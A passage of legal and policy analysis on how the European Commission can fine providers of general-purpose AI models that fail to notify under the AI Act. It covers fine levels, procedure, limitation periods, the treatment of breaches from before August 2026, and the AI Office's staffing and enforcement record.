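Duration is the easiest factor to measure when a provider misses a notification. Gravity should depend largely on what the provider did in the meantime. Notifying two months late deprives the AI Office of information, but this is less serious if the company evaluated its model and secured its weights on time than if it also exposed the public to risk by skipping that work. Signing the Code of Practice should help a provider less here than in other cases, because the Code does not cover notification.

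Nobody can yet predict the size of the fines, because the Commission has published no fining policy for these cases. EU merger control offers a rough comparison, since companies must notify large takeovers before completing them. In 2014 the Commission fined the fish farmer Marine Harvest €20 million, half for failing to notify a takeover in time and half for completing it without approval. This was far below the maximum, which was 10% of turnover for each infringement.

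#### Comparison with the Digital Markets Act

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) caps fines for missed notifications at 1% of worldwide turnover under Article 30(3), compared with 10% for breaches of a gatekeeper's main duties. The AI Act has no lower cap for missed notifications. A company with a turnover of €40 billion would face a fine of at most €400 million for a missed DMA notification and €1.2 billion for a missed notification under Article 52 of the AI Act.

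The DMA reasonably treats failing to send a document as less serious than the conduct the law is meant to prevent, but there is a case for treating AI models differently. The Commission can find out how many users a platform has from public sources, but a company can train a powerful model without anyone outside knowing. The notification therefore matters more to the regulator, and a company has more to gain by withholding it. The Commission can also still punish the two kinds of breach differently under a single maximum, and would probably have to justify a fine near 3% for lateness alone.

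### The procedure

The Commission's implementing regulation, which has applied since August 2026, sets out how the Commission can fine a model provider. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) concerns a separate draft about AI systems, so that draft is not a reliable guide to the rules on models.

1. The AI Office investigates. It can request information and evaluate the model before any formal proceedings begin.
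2. The Commission opens proceedings.
3. It sends the provider its preliminary findings.
4. The provider has at least 21 days to reply in writing, in no more than 50 pages plus evidence. It can ask for more time before the deadline expires.
5. The Commission fines the provider or closes the case. It can reopen a closed case if, for instance, it relied on misleading information.

The provider can see the Commission's file only after it receives the preliminary findings. It then gets the documents mentioned in the findings, with other companies' secrets removed. The provider can name a few outside lawyers and technical experts, who can normally see the full versions but must not share them with the provider. These rules could matter if the Commission relies on a cloud company's records to show how many chips a training run used.

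A provider can challenge a fine before the EU courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. An ordinary action against a designation does not carry the risk of a harsher decision, because the courts can only annul the designation or let it stand.

The Commission can order interim measures, including a ban on making the model available, before it opens proceedings. It can do so only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage, for example to health, and preliminary evidence of an infringement. A late notification would provide that evidence, but the Commission would also have to show that the model itself posed such a risk.

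#### Time limits for the Commission

The Commission has five years to impose a fine. For a continuing breach, the five years start when the breach ends. Each formal step, such as an information request or an invitation to a structured dialogue, restarts the period, up to a total of ten years. Court proceedings suspend the period.

Suppose a company should have notified the Commission by 25 January 2027 but does so on 1 June. If the breach lasted until then, the Commission can fine the company until 1 June 2032. If it sends the company an information request about the delay on 1 March 2030, the five-year period restarts and runs to 1 March 2035. Further steps could extend it to 1 June 2037 at the latest.

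#### Periodic penalties

Many EU laws let the Commission charge a company for every day that it fails to comply. Uuk pointed out that Article 101 mentions such periodic penalty payments without setting their amount, grounds or procedure, and recommended that the Commission specify these. The final regulation still mentions the payments only in its rules on time limits. Without a clear legal basis, the Commission would find it hard to impose them.

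Uuk worries that a single fine may not make a company fix a continuing problem quickly. This concern is more convincing for safety work, which can cost a great deal, than for notifications. A company that has been fined for failing to notify gains very little by continuing to withhold the notification, since the Commission now knows about the model and can designate it.

### Notifications missed before August 2026

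The duty to notify has applied since 2 August 2025, but the AI Act's *Article 113* expressly delayed the power to fine in Article 101 until 2 August 2026. Simmons & Simmons' *Enforcement of the EU AI Act* argues that the investigative powers in Articles 88 to 93 did not fully apply in the first year either. Those articles are in Chapter IX, which is not among the parts of the Act that took effect early. The AI Office can now use these powers to ask about events in 2025, because Article 91 does not limit requests to recent information.

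The Commission's power to fine a provider for a breach it finds depends mainly on whether the breach had ended by 2 August 2026. The Commission states in its guidelines that it will use fines against providers "who are not fully compliant on that date".

| What happened to a notification due on 18 August 2025 | Can the Commission fine the provider? |
|---|---|
| The provider sent it in December 2025. | Probably not |
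| The provider sent it on 10 August 2026. | Arguably, for eight days |
| The provider has still not sent it. | Probably, for the time since 2 August 2026 |

The first answer follows from a rule in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights that forbids a heavier penalty than the one that applied at the time of the offence. The provider's breach was over before any penalty applied. The Commission could reply that lawmakers had published Article 101 in 2024, so the provider knew about the fines in advance. But under the Act, the article would not apply for another year, and providers were entitled to rely on that.

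The other two answers assume that a failure to notify continues until the provider notifies. A provider could dispute this by citing Marine Harvest, an appeal in which the Court of Justice held in 2020 that failing to notify a merger is an "instantaneous" infringement, complete at the moment the company should have acted. If a missed AI notification is also instantaneous, the infringement was complete on 18 August 2025 and the Commission cannot fine it. The same reading would start the five-year limit at the missed deadline instead of on the day the provider notifies.

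The comparison is imperfect because a merger notification has to come before the merger, so a company that has already merged can no longer comply. An AI notification is still useful a year late, because the model may be on the market for years and the AI Office has to supervise it throughout. The words "without delay" also fit better with a duty that continues after the two weeks have passed. The Commission's reading is therefore better, but a provider facing a large fine could make a serious argument against it.

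The dispute matters less if the provider also neglected its Article 55 duties. Evaluating a model and keeping it secure are clearly continuing obligations, so the Commission can fine a provider for failing to meet them after 2 August 2026, regardless of when its notification was due.

### The record so far

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced any fine or designation under Chapter V. It could in theory have designated a model without the public knowing, since neither Article 52 nor the implementing regulation requires it to publish individual decisions. Uuk had asked for public summaries of evaluations, partly so that the European Parliament and the press could judge the Commission's work, but the final regulation does not provide for them.

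The Commission has been more forceful in public. Cornelißen quotes Regnier, who said on 11 September that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases.

Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Benifei complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face from a company blog post.

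Others doubt that the Office has enough people. Agence Europe reports that 40 of its 140 staff members work on AI safety. Christoph wrote in May that the unit for models with systemic risk was small and the supply of qualified outside evaluators even smaller. He cited a report in which the think tank Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that more access will not be enough, because companies still partly define what "safe" and "frontier" mean. This criticism applies less to notification than to safety testing, because the notification threshold is a number. However, providers still estimate their own compute, and the Office sees their assumptions only if they notify or if it asks. Martino Lena also mentions a Hungarian proposal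 to place EU safety teams inside the leading labs. Such a team would probably know about a large training run at its lab, but the EU could only place teams in companies it already knew about.

The Commission replies that it will try dialogue before using its formal powers. Its help desk calls the technical dialogues a "first tool of choice". When asked about staff numbers, Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen pointed to support from ENISA and to powers that, from August, would make it mandatory to comply with requests for information and access.

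The Commission's record under the Digital Services Act gives some support for starting enforcement slowly. Christoph recounts that it opened proceedings against X within months of the rules taking effect in 2023 and fined nobody in the first year, but that platforms took the rules more seriously once they saw it asking questions. It fined X €120 million in December 2025, two years after opening the case. But the Commission had a larger team for that law, with years of experience in competition cases.

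Staff shortages should hamper the search for missing notifications less than they hamper safety evaluations. Checking a compute estimate takes a few documents and some arithmetic, whereas testing a model for dangerous abilities can take a team weeks. Dialogue is the weaker part of the Commission's approach to finding missing notifications, because a company that has decided not to notify is unlikely to volunteer for a meeting. The August requests went mainly to companies outside the dialogues, which are the most likely to have an unnotified model. Asking directly about training compute in the next round of requests would take the Office very little work.
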